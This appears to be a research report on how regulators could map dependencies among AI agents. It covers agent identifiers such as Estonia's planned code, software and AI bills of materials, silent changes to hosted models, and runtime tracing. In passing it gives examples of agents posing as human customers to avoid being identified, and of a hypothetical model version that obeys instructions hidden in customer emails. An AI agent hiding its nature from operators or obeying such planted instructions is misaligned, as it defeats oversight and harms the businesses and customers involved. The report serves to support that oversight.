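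Some sign-in services already avoid this for people. OpenID Connect, a standard for signing in to one website through an account at another, lets the account provider give each website a different code for the same person. The provider can make each code by combining the person's internal account number with the website's name and a secret value, then running them through a hash function, whose output looks random. The same inputs always produce the same code, so a website recognises a returning visitor, but two websites that compare their codes cannot tell that they have the same visitor.

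An agent's provider could issue it such codes too, and could withdraw them. A code would show websites that the same account had returned and that the provider vouched for it, without revealing the owner's name. The provider could still identify the owner if a court ordered it to. The technique is in use for people, but applying it widely to agents remains a proposal. It is also easy to undermine, because two shops can still link a customer who gives both the same email address.

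These codes would make a dependency map less accurate if every agent had them. An authority that received one code from a search tool and another from a payment service could not tell that both belonged to firm 3's agent, so it would count one agent as two. Companies have a weaker claim to anonymity than private individuals, at least from a regulator. An authority could require companies to use their LEIs in its reports and leave the separate codes to agents that work for individuals.

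### Estonia's agent code

Estonia could be the first country to put agent identifiers into law. Its residents already have an eleven-digit personal code, which banks, pharmacies and state registers use. The code is not secret. People prove it is theirs with an ID card or phone and a PIN.

The Estonian government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (June 2026) set out a plan for agents that could act for people, companies or organisations within fixed limits. For example, an owner could let an agent view data or prepare a payment without giving it access to everything. Gizmodo noted that the prime minister had not explained how the government would enforce the plan or which agents it would cover.

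Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, described the design under discussion that August in *Built for Delegation* (2026), which he wrote in a personal capacity. Each person would get a second code, probably starting with 9, for all their agents to use, and would keep it when they changed software. Ilves compared this to an accountant filing a client's taxes under the accountant's own code, which lets the tax office see that the accountant is not the client, what the client has authorised and when that authority ends.

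By October, the Estonian government had narrowed its plan for registering AI agents. It had first intended to let individuals and companies register several agents each, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which drew on a report by the public broadcaster ERR. Under the narrower plan, only individuals could register agents, one each, and the government would see how this worked before going further.

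Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism, calling the draft incomplete and contradictory and warning that it could be dangerous if adopted as written. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, said that registration alone would not make an agent secure. The agent would also need to be able to prove its identity and sign documents as securely as a person does with an ID card. If people gave broad powers to agents with weaker protection, the security of the whole system could fall. Estonia's data protection regulator also questioned what an entry in the register could prove, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent’s leash in the receiving system*.

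The State Chancellery was the only government body that approved the draft by the deadline, and none of the ministries did. The Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости (2026) reported that the government had allowed only 12 days for comments, so the missing approvals are weak evidence of opposition.

The economy minister, Liina Vahtras, said the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, not give agents identities of their own. She also argued that agents need state regulation because people already give them credit card details. Her reply addresses the fear that Estonia was about to treat software as a person, but it does not answer Ansper. If the new code is as public as the personal code, anyone could type it in, and a service would still need a secure way to check who was using it. A separate state project, RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait*,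 is working on how public services could verify an agent's authority.

Estonia's cabinet approved a bill on 12 November that would amend the country's Public Information Act, according to *Estonia’s Code for AI* (Teige, 2026). The bill still needed a vote in parliament.

Even if the code works as intended, it will add little to a dependency map because it identifies the agent's owner but not the product, version or running copy. Companies also cannot register in the first stage, although their agents matter most for the kind of failures that worry regulators.

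### Agents that do not declare themselves

Every scheme described here depends on the agent, or the company running it, presenting an identifier. An agent can instead open an ordinary web browser and sign in with its owner's password, which makes it look like a normal customer to the website's operator. The operator might notice unusually fast clicks, but some people use automated tools for other reasons, and an agent can slow down.

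Honest users, like criminals, can have a reason to hide that they are using an agent. Flanagan points out that an agent that compares prices and buys the cheapest product never sees a shop's advertisements or upgrade offers. If shops respond by blocking agents or charging them more, honest users will prefer agents that look like people.

The agents that declare themselves may therefore differ from the rest, which would distort any figures based on them. Five of the six agents in the earlier example depend on M. If agents 3, 4 and 5 did not declare themselves, a register would show only two of three agents depending on M. If only agent 6 were missing, it would show all five depending on M.

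Financial regulators made the LEI hard to avoid by making it a condition of trading. Since 2018, EU investment firms have had to refuse trades from client companies that should have an LEI but lack one. Payment services and model providers could similarly refuse business customers that did not identify themselves and their agents. Model providers are well placed to do this because a business needs an account to use their models, even if its agent later poses as a person on someone else's website. Agents that run on downloaded models or use personal accounts for business would still escape the rule.

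## Did software bills of materials help when they were needed?

Even a perfect identifier for an agent would not show what the agent contains. Ordinary software has the same problem, because most programs include free components that other people wrote. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of these components and how they relate. A US executive order brought SBOMs into federal software buying in 2021. Within months, the discovery of a serious flaw in a very common component tested whether SBOMs were useful.

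### How to search for a component

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies set out what an SBOM should contain in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). For each component, the list should give its name, version, producer, licence, at least one standard identifier, and a hash of its file, which changes if anyone alters the file. The list should also record who made it, when, and with what tool.

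Suppose a hospital runs a payroll program. The program includes a reporting tool, which contains Log4j, a free component that records what a program does.

| Component | Version | Contained in |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll program | 8.2 | |
| Web framework | 5.1 | Payroll program |
| Reporting tool | 3.0 | Payroll program |
| Log4j | 2.14 | Reporting tool |

When someone announces a flaw in versions of Log4j before 2.15, the hospital searches all its SBOMs for Log4j's identifier and checks the version numbers. The last column shows that Log4j came with the reporting tool, so the payroll company needs a new version of that tool. A match doesn't prove the hospital is in danger, because the payroll program may never use the faulty part of Log4j. The payroll company can issue a security advisory that says whether it does.

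If the list included only the components directly inside the payroll program, the search would find nothing. The US government's first minimum standard, published in July 2021, required only that level of detail.

### The Log4j emergency

In 2013, the volunteers who maintain Log4j accepted a new feature with a serious flaw. An attacker who could get certain text into a program's log could take control of the computer. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw privately on 24 November 2021. It became public on 9 December, a day before the fixed version came out.

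The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) explains why many organisations struggled to find Log4j in their software. Almost 7,000 open-source projects depended on it, but it had no customer list. Programmers had often embedded it in other components, where common scanning tools had trouble detecting it. Many organisations had to wait for their suppliers to work out which products contained it. Researchers then found more flaws, and the Log4j team released three further updates by 28 December. An organisation that had not recorded where it found Log4j the first time would have had to search again.

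One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on its response, equivalent to roughly 16 people working full time for a year. That figure covers the whole response, including repairs, so it does not show how much time a good component list would have saved.

The Board also spoke to groups representing organisations that used SBOMs, and none reported having used one to find Log4j. The Board pointed to inconsistent field descriptions, missing version numbers and a lack of automatic ways to use the lists. This is good evidence that SBOMs did not help much in 2021, but weaker evidence about whether they could help, because the first minimum standard was only five months old. The organisations that responded best already understood where they used Log4j, so a good inventory did help, even if it was not an SBOM.

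There was also no shared list of products that contained Log4j, so CISA opened a public one on 13 December, during the emergency. Researchers and suppliers helped to fill it in.

Companies that sell SBOM tools often say that, with SBOMs, a search for Log4j could have taken minutes. That is plausible for a firm with complete SBOMs in one database, but it is hypothetical. CISA writes that SBOMs significantly improve response times but cites no data. Better evidence would come from comparing how long firms with and without searchable SBOMs took to find the same flaw.

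### The rules in the US and the EU

President Biden's May 2021 executive order made SBOMs part of a plan to improve the security of software the government buys. The White House budget office later required software makers to sign a form, separate from any SBOM, stating that they followed secure development practices.

The budget office withdrew that requirement on 23 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) reports that the office criticised "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) notes that the Trump administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into procurement regulations. Agencies can now decide for themselves whether to ask for SBOMs, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

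Lipner, who heads the software industry group SAFECode, replied that the form was not especially burdensome, because any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the underlying standard anyway. His defence of the form does not show that anyone used the SBOMs agencies collected.

CISA published its new minimum elements six months after the withdrawal. They cover components at every level, so an SBOM for the payroll program should now include Log4j. If a field is empty, the author should state whether the information is unknown or withheld. The document raises the US government's standard for SBOMs but creates no new legal duty, and the government stopped setting a common rule for its own suppliers in the same year.

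Medical devices are an exception. Since March 2023, US law has required makers of many internet-connected devices to include an SBOM when they apply for approval to sell them.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is much broader and covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. It entered into force in December 2024. Makers have had to report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting since 11 September 2026, according to *SBOMs Under Pressure* (Trent, 2026), and must produce an SBOM from 11 December 2027. But the Act requires the SBOM to cover top-level components "at the very least", so the payroll company could comply without listing Log4j. Makers keep the SBOM in their technical files and do not have to publish it.

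### Do different tools produce the same list?

Companies usually create SBOMs with software that scans a program's files. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran six such tools on 3,287 open-source projects. On average, two tools agreed on only 8% to 13% of the components, depending on the programming language. A year later, newer versions of the tools agreed with each other no better, and each tool's results matched its own from a year earlier on only about half of the components.

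To learn which tool was right when the tools disagreed, Wang and colleagues also checked 100 Python projects by hand. GitHub's tool did best, finding 58.5% of the components, but it produced usable lists for only 36 of the projects. If a firm had 200 programs containing Log4j and its tool found components at that rate, a search would miss 83 of them. The poor results were partly due to the projects themselves, where about three quarters of the components had no stated version.

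In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of such differences. They ran three tools on 2,050 JavaScript projects and 1,276 Rust projects and compared the results with lockfiles, which record the exact version of every component a program installs.

| Tool | Share of JavaScript components listed | Share of Rust components listed |
|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 99% | 99% |
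| Syft | 44% | 100% |
| Trivy | 33% | 84% |

The low JavaScript scores mostly reflect a choice about what to count. Syft and Trivy often leave out components that programmers use only for building or testing. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 components that the finished program needed and none of the 4,930 that only its developers used. That list might satisfy a hospital looking for Log4j, but it would not satisfy a regulator worried about attacks on developers' tools. Prado and colleagues suggest listing both kinds and labelling each one.

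Other gaps are harder to defend. When the researchers removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs. Searching an empty SBOM for Log4j gives the same result as searching the complete SBOM of a program that doesn't contain it. CISA wants buyers to be able to treat a missing component as a sign that they are safe, but that only works if the SBOM is complete.

*Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in SBOMs that GitHub generated for 10,000 popular projects. The SBOMs included nested components only when the component above them had a version number. In the hospital example, the SBOM could therefore omit Log4j if the reporting tool had no version number.

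None of the 10,000 lists met the 2021 minimum standard, because they did not name the suppliers of components. The three tools that Prado and colleagues tested also left the supplier field empty every time. The omission matters more to a regulator than to a programmer, because the field connects a component to a company.

The studies give little support for CISA's statement that buyers can now expect SBOM data to be accurate. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a review of earlier research, describes similar problems. But all three 2026 studies scanned public open-source projects. A company that creates an SBOM while building its own product knows more about what went into it and may produce a better list.

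### Does anyone read them?

Wang and colleagues cite a Linux Foundation survey in which 90% of 341 organisations were carrying out or planning an SBOM strategy. The figure does not show how many suppliers produce SBOMs or how many buyers search them, because it includes organisations that were only planning, and a strategy could mean producing SBOMs, using them or both.

Critics suspect that many companies produce SBOMs to satisfy a rule and then forget about them. Prado and colleagues cite a review in which generating SBOMs was the most common function of SBOM tools, offered by 64% of them. This supports the suspicion only weakly, since a buyer needs just one good tool for searching SBOMs. Trent argues that SBOMs may also not match how people now write software, because AI coding assistants add code that a traditional SBOM never records.

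Supporters of SBOMs accept part of this criticism. Allan Friedman led much of the US government's early work on SBOMs. In an interview described in *Software Transparency Is Changing* (Schleifer, 2026), he discussed why knowing what is inside software is only the beginning. CISA likewise describes an SBOM on its own as just data.

They reply that SBOMs are worth the effort once an organisation can search all of them together. Suppose a firm runs 500 programs and stores each SBOM as an email attachment. For every new flaw, someone has to open 500 files. If the firm loads them into one database, it can check all 500 with a single search and repeat that search each time the Log4j team announces another fix. The firm must still add new SBOMs as its programs change, but it does most of the work before the emergency.

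This argument is reasonable, and it also explains why the early results were so poor. A firm with SBOMs for only 50 of its 500 programs would still have had to check the other 450 some other way. The benefit therefore comes late, and the lists can look like paperwork for years before then.

### From separate lists to a map

Even if every firm could search its own SBOMs perfectly, a regulator would still have to ask each firm whether it used Log4j. The Board found in 2022 that US federal agencies had no central inventory of their software. It recommended that CISA explore creating one and map the agencies' direct and indirect dependencies.

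The EU has taken a small step in this direction. The Cyber Resilience Act allows national authorities to request SBOMs for chosen types of product, to assess how far the EU depends on particular components. The authorities may then share combined, anonymous results. These results could show that thousands of products contain Log4j, but not which hospitals run them.

To find the hospitals, a regulator would need to join two kinds of record. SBOMs show which products contain a component, and firms' inventories show who runs each product. Suppose 1,000 firms each run 50 products, chosen from 2,000 on the market. If every firm sent in the SBOMs for its products, the regulator would receive 50,000 files, many of them copies. If each supplier sent one SBOM per product and each firm sent one list of its products, the regulator would receive only 3,000 files. An older version of the payroll program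 may contain a different release of Log4j, so firms would also have to state which version of each product they run, and suppliers would have to send an SBOM for each version still in use.

The join fails if the lists use different names for the same component. In one JavaScript project, Prado and colleagues found that two of three tools listed a component as "react-dom", an alias the programmers had given it, while the third used its real name, "@hot-loader/react-dom". A search for either name would miss some of the lists. This is another reason to settle on identifiers before collecting data. A regulator would also have to deal with suppliers who want to keep their component lists secret.

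The same approach could work for agents. In the six-agent example, vendor V could file one list for the agent it sells to firms 3, 4 and 5, and the firms would only have to report that they use it. But an online service can change far more often than a payroll program, and CISA warns that sending a new SBOM after every change could overwhelm the supplier and the customer. An ordinary scan of V's files could also find only the code that connects to model M and miss the model itself, which runs on its developer's computers.

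## What goes into an AI bill of materials, and how is a model version recorded?

An AI bill of materials extends an SBOM to cover models, datasets and connections to outside services, which an ordinary software scan can miss. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. It lists 50 elements in seven clusters to add to those in an ordinary SBOM.

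| Cluster | Elements | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the list, when and with what tool |
| System level properties | 9 | The whole system's producer, version, components and data flows |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, producer, hash, training and origins |
| Datasets | 10 | Each dataset's source, content, sensitivity and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software and a link to a hardware list |
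| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications and known flaws |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and figures such as uptime |

The guidance is voluntary, but the law firm Morgan Lewis expects buyers to start asking for these lists in contracts (*US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, 2026). It also notes that the lists overlap with documents the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

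The guidance has no separate cluster for agents. A company lists an agent as one component of a larger system and describes its outside connections under "system data flow". That element covers calls to other companies' services, web searches and the protocols agents use to communicate. The guidance also has a dependency element, but it applies only when one piece of software includes another or derives from it. Vendor V's agent does neither when it calls model M over the internet, so the connection from V to M belongs under data flow. A data flow entry can be a link, a reference or a plain description, so two vendors could describe the same model in different words, making their entries hard to match by computer.

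The group considered an element recording how much an agent can decide on its own, but left it out, noting that countries may cover this in other ways, such as safety rules. A list could therefore show that an agent is connected to a refund tool without showing whether a person must approve each refund.

### A record for agent 3

Suppose firm 3 uses V's agent to answer customers and has connected it to its own order database and refund tool. If V discloses nothing beyond its contract, firm 3 could fill in the main fields as follows.

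| Field | Firm 3's entry | Who could fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| List's author | Firm 3 | |
| System name and producer | Customer service agent, V | |
| System version | May release, if V announces its releases | V |
| System components | Order database and refund tool; V's components unknown | V |
| System data flow | Customers' messages go to V; onward path unknown | V |
| Model name and producer | Unknown | V |
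| Model version | Unknown | V or M's developer |
| Model hash | Unknown | M's developer |
| Training data | Unknown | M's developer |
| Security controls | Firm 3's own access rules; V's filters unknown | V |

V can name the model but may want to keep the name secret. If so, V should mark the field "withheld" rather than "unknown", so that a regulator knows to ask V.

Under the G7 guidance, a model can also have more than one producer, because one company may train it and another adapt it. CISA's rules for ordinary SBOMs allow only one producer per component. If V had adapted M, the record could name both V and M's developer.

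### The two file formats

The G7 guidance covers what to record but not the file format. The two widely used formats are SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, and CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP.

SPDX added fields for models and datasets in April 2024. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how volunteers assessed 103 candidate fields. They kept 20 for models and made only five compulsory, because they wanted a list that real projects could complete. SPDX's *AI* profile also requires both the licence each model's producer declares and the licence the list's author concludes applies. Fields for a model's limitations and training are optional.

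CycloneDX treats a model as a component with an attached model card that describes the model's training, uses and limitations. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (2026) shows how to identify a model on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The identifier combines the model's address on the site with a commit hash, a code for the exact version of its folder. If the model was built from an earlier one, a "pedigree" field lists the earlier model.

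Both formats suit downloadable models better than hosted ones, and both are changing. In January, SPDX (2026) released a test version of SPDX 3.1 that adds a profile for online services. According to OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon*, the next version, due in autumn 2026, will separately record which tools an agent may call and what it actually does.

### What a hash can identify

Hashes work for model files as they do for the files in an ordinary SBOM. If someone changes even one of the billions of weights in a model file, the numbers the model learned in training, the file's hash changes completely. Two firms whose files have the same hash can therefore be confident that they have the same file. Large models often span several files, so the firms must compare the hash of each one. Alibaba's Qwen-7B, for example, has eight files of weights.

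A commit hash is less precise for this purpose, because it also changes when someone edits the folder's documentation. Two firms could report different commit hashes for identical weights.

Developers often alter a model after its release, and each method affects the hash differently:

- Fine-tuning trains the model further on new data. It changes the weights and therefore the hash.
- Quantisation compresses the model by storing its weights less precisely. One Qwen folder offers four compressed files of the same model, and each has a different hash.
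- An adapter adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original file alone. The original's hash stays the same even though the model now behaves differently, so the record must list the adapter too.

A fine-tuned model's hash is not similar to its parent's. A regulator who searched for a faulty model by hash alone would miss every model derived from it, so the record also needs the model's lineage. CycloneDX's example of lineage names a Meta Llama model as the ancestor but gives no version. If only one version of the ancestor had a flaw, that entry would not show whether the derived model came from the flawed version. Even with the version, lineage would only narrow the search for affected models, because further training can remove a flaw.

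### Hosted models that change under one name

Customers of a hosted model never receive the model file, so they can't hash it. The developer could publish a hash, but customers would have no simple way to check that the answers they get came from that file. Cryptographic proofs could verify this, but one method takes several minutes per proof for a fairly small model, and a much faster one needs the provider's cooperation.

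In practice, customers rely on names to identify a model version. A moving name, such as "M-latest", points to whichever version the developer currently chooses, while a dated snapshot name, such as OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06, should keep pointing to the same version.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) examines how stable such names are. The researchers tracked 189 endpoints, each one model offered by one host, for more than four months. Every hour, they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to its most likely next words or word fragments. These values vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so they counted only large and unusual shifts.

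They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. All but three affected open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and host. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

A date in a model's name did not guarantee that the model stayed the same. The OpenAI snapshot showed no change between June and December 2025, while the undated "gpt-4o" on Microsoft's Azure cloud changed once. But deepseek-r1-0528, an open-weight model with a date in its name, also changed at the host Crusoe. The developer of an open-weight model chooses its name, but the host decides how to run it, so a record needs to identify both.

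The endpoints changed about 0.86 times a year on average. If changes came at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in a year would be

1 − e^(−0.86) = 0.58, or 58%.

The average covers rates from zero at OpenAI to 2.2 changes a year at the host Fireworks. It also includes changes that may not matter to users, because the test can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. One of the 37 was probably a superficial change in how the software displayed text. The researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply. The other two would not give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it made changes regularly.

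Chauvin and colleagues also cite older work by Chen, Zaharia and Zou. In 2022, the three found that a third of the machine learning services they tested had shifted significantly, but those services predated today's chatbots. Their well-known 2023 comparison of ChatGPT's behaviour over time used versions that OpenAI had openly labelled as different, so it is not evidence of silent changes.

### The same model with different settings

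An agent's behaviour can change even when its model does not, so a record of the model's version alone can miss the cause. One cause is a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. According to Chauvin and colleagues, altered system prompts reached users of the chatbot Grok on the social network X three times in 2025. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a faulty update for the third.

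Other settings could affect agent 3 just as much.

| Setting | A change that could affect firm 3's refunds |
|---|---|
| System prompt | V raises the limit for automatic refunds from €50 to €500 |
| Tool list | Firm 3 rewrites the refund tool's description |
| Sampling settings | V makes the model's choices more random |
| Memory | The agent reuses a mistaken note from an earlier case |
| Safety filters | V stops screening messages for hidden instructions |
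| Surrounding software | An update repeats a refund request that timed out |

The model uses a tool's description to choose its actions, so *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) recommends recording each tool's name, description and inputs as well as its software version.

The main sampling setting, temperature, controls how often a model picks a less likely option. The model gives each option a score z and picks it with a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose the two options are "refuse", which scores 2, and "approve", which scores 1. The model approves about 0.7% of the time at a temperature of 0.2 and about 27% of the time at a temperature of 1.

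*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "Agent Bill of Materials" that would include system prompts, starting memory and MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents). The G7 guidance has no element for the system prompt, and vendors may not want to share theirs. V could instead put its settings in one file and report the file's hash. A new hash would show the regulator that something had changed without revealing what. V would need to leave out details that vary with each conversation, such as the date or the customer's name, because they would constantly change the hash.

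### How complete are automatically generated lists?

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an OWASP tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads. The tool scores each one for completeness, and the average score was 54 out of 100.

| Information | Share of lists that include it |
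|---|---|
| Model name, version and identifier | 100% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Training datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risk assessment | 10% |
| Meaningful description | 0.2% |

Nearly every list had something in the description field, but only 211 of the entries contained more than placeholder text. The score is therefore a poor measure of quality. Every list also gets 20 points for basic file information, such as a serial number.

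Some of the gaps may come from the tool rather than the models' developers. Eleven fields, including intended use, were empty in all 97,940 lists. At least one developer had likely stated an intended use, so the tool probably failed to find it. The first row of the table matters most to a regulator tracing a faulty model, and the lists were complete for that row. But they cover only models with public files, so they provide little information about hosted models.

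There is little evidence that anyone relies on these lists. Rajbahadur and colleagues report industrial pilots of the SPDX fields, ten interviews and a case study at one multinational company. The case study covered legal and ethical checklists and model documentation, but not a search for a faulty model. *AIGen* (2026) presents a tool that drafts lists from development records, but leaves tests on real projects for future work.

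### The smallest useful record

A regulator would need far fewer than 50 elements to find the agents exposed to a faulty model version. Each line of the record would name a user, the component it uses, the version it requests, the company that runs the component, and the dates the use began and ended. If a model name can point to different versions over time, the model's developers and hosts would add a history of which version it delivered. Anyone who altered a model would name the exact version they started from.

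To test this, suppose version M-7 obeys instructions hidden in customers' emails. The developer's history shows that "M-latest" delivered M-6 until 3 June, M-7 from 3 to 17 June, and M-8 after that. The developer also offers M-7 for download, and a seventh firm runs a compressed copy. On 20 June, the regulator has these lines for M and its users (leaving out who runs each component):

| User | Component and version | From | Until |
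|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | M-6 | 1 May | Still in use |
| Agent 2 | M-latest | 1 May | Still in use |
| V's agent | M-latest | 1 May | 10 June |
| V's agent | M-6 | 10 June | Still in use |
| Agents 3 and 4 | V's agent, May release | 1 May | Still in use |
| Agent 5 | V's agent, May release | 12 June | Still in use |
| Agent 7 | Compressed copy of M-7 | 5 June | Still in use |

Agent 2 used the faulty version from 3 to 17 June. V's agent used it from 3 to 10 June, which exposed agents 3 and 4 for that week. Agent 5 started too late to be affected. Agent 7 may still have the flaw, so the regulator should call its owner first.

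The regulator needs every part of the record. Without the history of "M-latest", it would see that the name now points to M-8 and could miss agents 2, 3 and 4. Without dates, agent 5 would wrongly look exposed, and without lineage, the regulator would miss agent 7. V's own release number would not have helped, because V changed models without issuing a new release.

The G7 elements include the time of the latest update but not the dates when a component was in use. A regulator that relied on G7 lists would have to keep every old copy to work out those dates. The smaller record also contains no prompts or training data, so companies have less reason to object to sharing it.

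It would still fail if a host changed a model without recording the change. Tracing a fault in V's system prompt would also require the settings hash. The example also assumes that V's agent uses one model at a time. Dated lines would not be enough if the agent chose a different model for each request.

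## How can a map keep up with agents that choose tools and peers while running?

A dated list of suppliers works when somebody decides in advance which ones an agent will use. Many agents make that choice themselves during a task, and nobody updates the list when they do. A regulator could instead build the map from traces, which show the calls an agent made. But engineers mostly use traces to find faults inside their own company's systems, so the regulator's map would have large gaps.

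### How a declared list goes wrong

Suppose vendor V tells a regulator on 1 June that its customer service agent uses model M and two tools. This list of the agent's declared dependencies is correct that day but wrong three days later, even though V has not changed the agent's code.

On 3 June, a customer of firm 3 asks about a late parcel. V's agent searches a tool registry, a catalogue of tools from many companies, and picks a parcel-tracking tool that V has never heard of. On 4 June, M has an outage from 10 a.m. to noon, and V's software automatically sends its requests to model N instead. During the outage, a customer writes in Finnish, so V's agent delegates the translation to T, another company's agent. T's operator chose the model T runs on, and V may not know which one it is.

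All three changes could be over before V next updates its list. If N turned out to have given harmful answers that morning, a regulator with only the list would wrongly conclude that firms 3, 4 and 5 were unaffected.

Narayanan and Nagaraj argue that fixed inventories fail because an agent's inputs, outputs and connections depend on what it is doing. They propose software that scans each agent's configuration files on a schedule and whenever someone changes them. The software would record the model, the tools, a hash of the system prompt and the declared suppliers.

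That would catch a programmer adding a tool, but it would miss all three of V's changes if the files said only that the agent may search the registry, switch to a backup model and hire other agents. The proposed system also reads telemetry, the operating data that software emits, but a call to an unlisted tool does not automatically change an agent's status. Only a shift in the agent's reasoning, a failure upstream or a new version of its model does.

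### Permitted, declared and runtime dependencies

A regulator could ask what an agent is allowed to use, what its vendor expects it to use, or what it has used.

| Dependency | Meaning | V's agent | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | The access rules allow it | All 200 tools in the registry | Judging the worst that could happen |
| Declared | The firm listed it in advance | M and two tools | Planning for failures |
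| Runtime | The agent used it in a given period | M, N, T and the parcel tool | Finding who a fault affected |

The permitted list is the longest and changes slowly. It shows what an attacker could reach by taking control of the agent. Narayanan and Nagaraj's risk score counts the tools a firm has registered for an agent, not the ones it calls. This makes sense because an agent may later use a tool it hasn't used before. But if one of the 200 tools failed, a search of permitted lists would flag every agent with access to the registry, whether or not it used that tool.

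Declared lists can include suppliers that an agent has never used. If 40 vendors that rely on M all name N as their backup, a regulator can see that an outage at M would send all their traffic to N at once. Runtime records would show this only after it had happened. A regulator should therefore not delete a declared supplier just because no agent has called it.

Comparing the lists can also reveal problems. If an agent uses a tool that its vendor has not declared, the declared list is out of date. If it uses a tool that its access rules forbid, the vendor has a security problem.

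A firm could keep the declared list accurate by sending all of an agent's calls through a gateway, a program that blocks any destination not on the list. V's agent then couldn't use a new tool until a person approved it. If V had forgotten to list N, the gateway would have blocked the switch to N, causing a two-hour outage. The delay and outage risk may be worth accepting for an agent that moves money, but probably not for one that answers questions about parcels.

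### How a trace follows a task

A trace consists of timed records that engineers call spans, one for each step of a task. The software builds it as follows:

1. The first program to receive a request generates a random trace identifier.
2. It opens a span for its own step, with a separate identifier and a start time.
3. When it calls another program, it sends both identifiers along with the request.
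4. The called program opens its own span with the same trace identifier, and records the caller's span as its "parent".
5. Each program adds an end time when its step finishes and sends the span to a database. The database groups spans by trace identifier and uses the parents to put them in order.

The W3C Trace Context standard defines how to carry the identifiers in an ordinary web request. Programs can also pass them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), according to the software company TrueFoundry.

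Each program only copies the identifiers it received, so no central office has to issue them. But if one program in the chain drops them, the next one starts a new trace, and a single task looks like two unrelated ones.

### A graph from five records

Suppose the Finnish customer asks firm 3 for a refund during M's outage. The calling side writes each of these spans, and all five have the same trace identifier.

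| Span | Parent | Start | Calling side | Called side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 10:00:00 | Firm 3's website | V's agent | Answered after 9 seconds |
| B | A | 10:00:01 | V's agent | M | Timed out after 3 seconds |
| C | A | 10:00:04 | V's agent | N | Answered after 1 second |
| D | A | 10:00:05 | V's agent | T | Answered after 3 seconds |
| E | D | 10:00:06 | T | N | Answered after 1 second |

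Each span gives one arrow of the dependency graph:

- Firm 3 → V's agent
- V's agent → M
- V's agent → N
- V's agent → T
- T → N

Firm 3 and V had declared only the first two. The graph also shows that T runs on N. If N had failed as well, V would have lost both its backup model and its translator. V could not have seen this risk from its own contracts.

The parent column links the arrows into a path. Without it, the regulator would know that T uses N, but not whether T used it for V's request. T might use N for Finnish and another model for French.

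As traces come in, the database can merge repeated arrows and keep a count with the times of first and last use. An arrow from V's agent to N used only from 10 a.m. to noon on 4 June would indicate a temporary switch.

An arrow shows that the agent used something, but not whether it needed it. Failures help show whether it did. Span B failed and span A still succeeded, so V's agent could complete this task without M. The EU's register of technology contracts records only each firm's own opinion of how replaceable a supplier is. Traces from real outages would be a good way to test those opinions, although one successful refund would not prove that N could handle all of V's work.

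### The OpenTelemetry fields for agents

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for telemetry, so that one database can read records from many suppliers' programs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines the fields for creating and calling agents. These matter most for a map:

| Field | What it records | When to fill it in |
|---|---|---|
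| Operation name | The type of step, such as calling an agent | Always |
| Provider name | The AI provider, as far as the software can tell | Always |
| Agent name and version | Which agent ran | When available |
| Requested model | The name the caller asked for, such as "gpt-4" | When available |
| Responding model | The name of the model that answered, such as "gpt-4-0613" | Recommended |
| Server address | Where the request went | Recommended |
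| Error type | The reason for a failure, such as a timeout | If the step failed |

The two model fields matter because a name like "M-latest" can point to different versions over time. If V requests "M-latest" and M-7 responds, the span can record both names. A regulator counting calls by version needs the responding name. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* builds the title of each model call from the requested name, so a count based on titles would group M-6 and M-7 together. But the provider supplies the responding name, so if the provider changes a model without renaming it, the span won't show the change.

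The provider field, one of only two in the table that are always compulsory, may name the wrong company. Many companies accept requests in OpenAI's format, so software may record "openai" when another company's model gave the answer. OpenTelemetry warns of this and suggests checking the model names and server address. The agent fields also have no place for a company's LEI, so somebody would have to match server addresses to companies.

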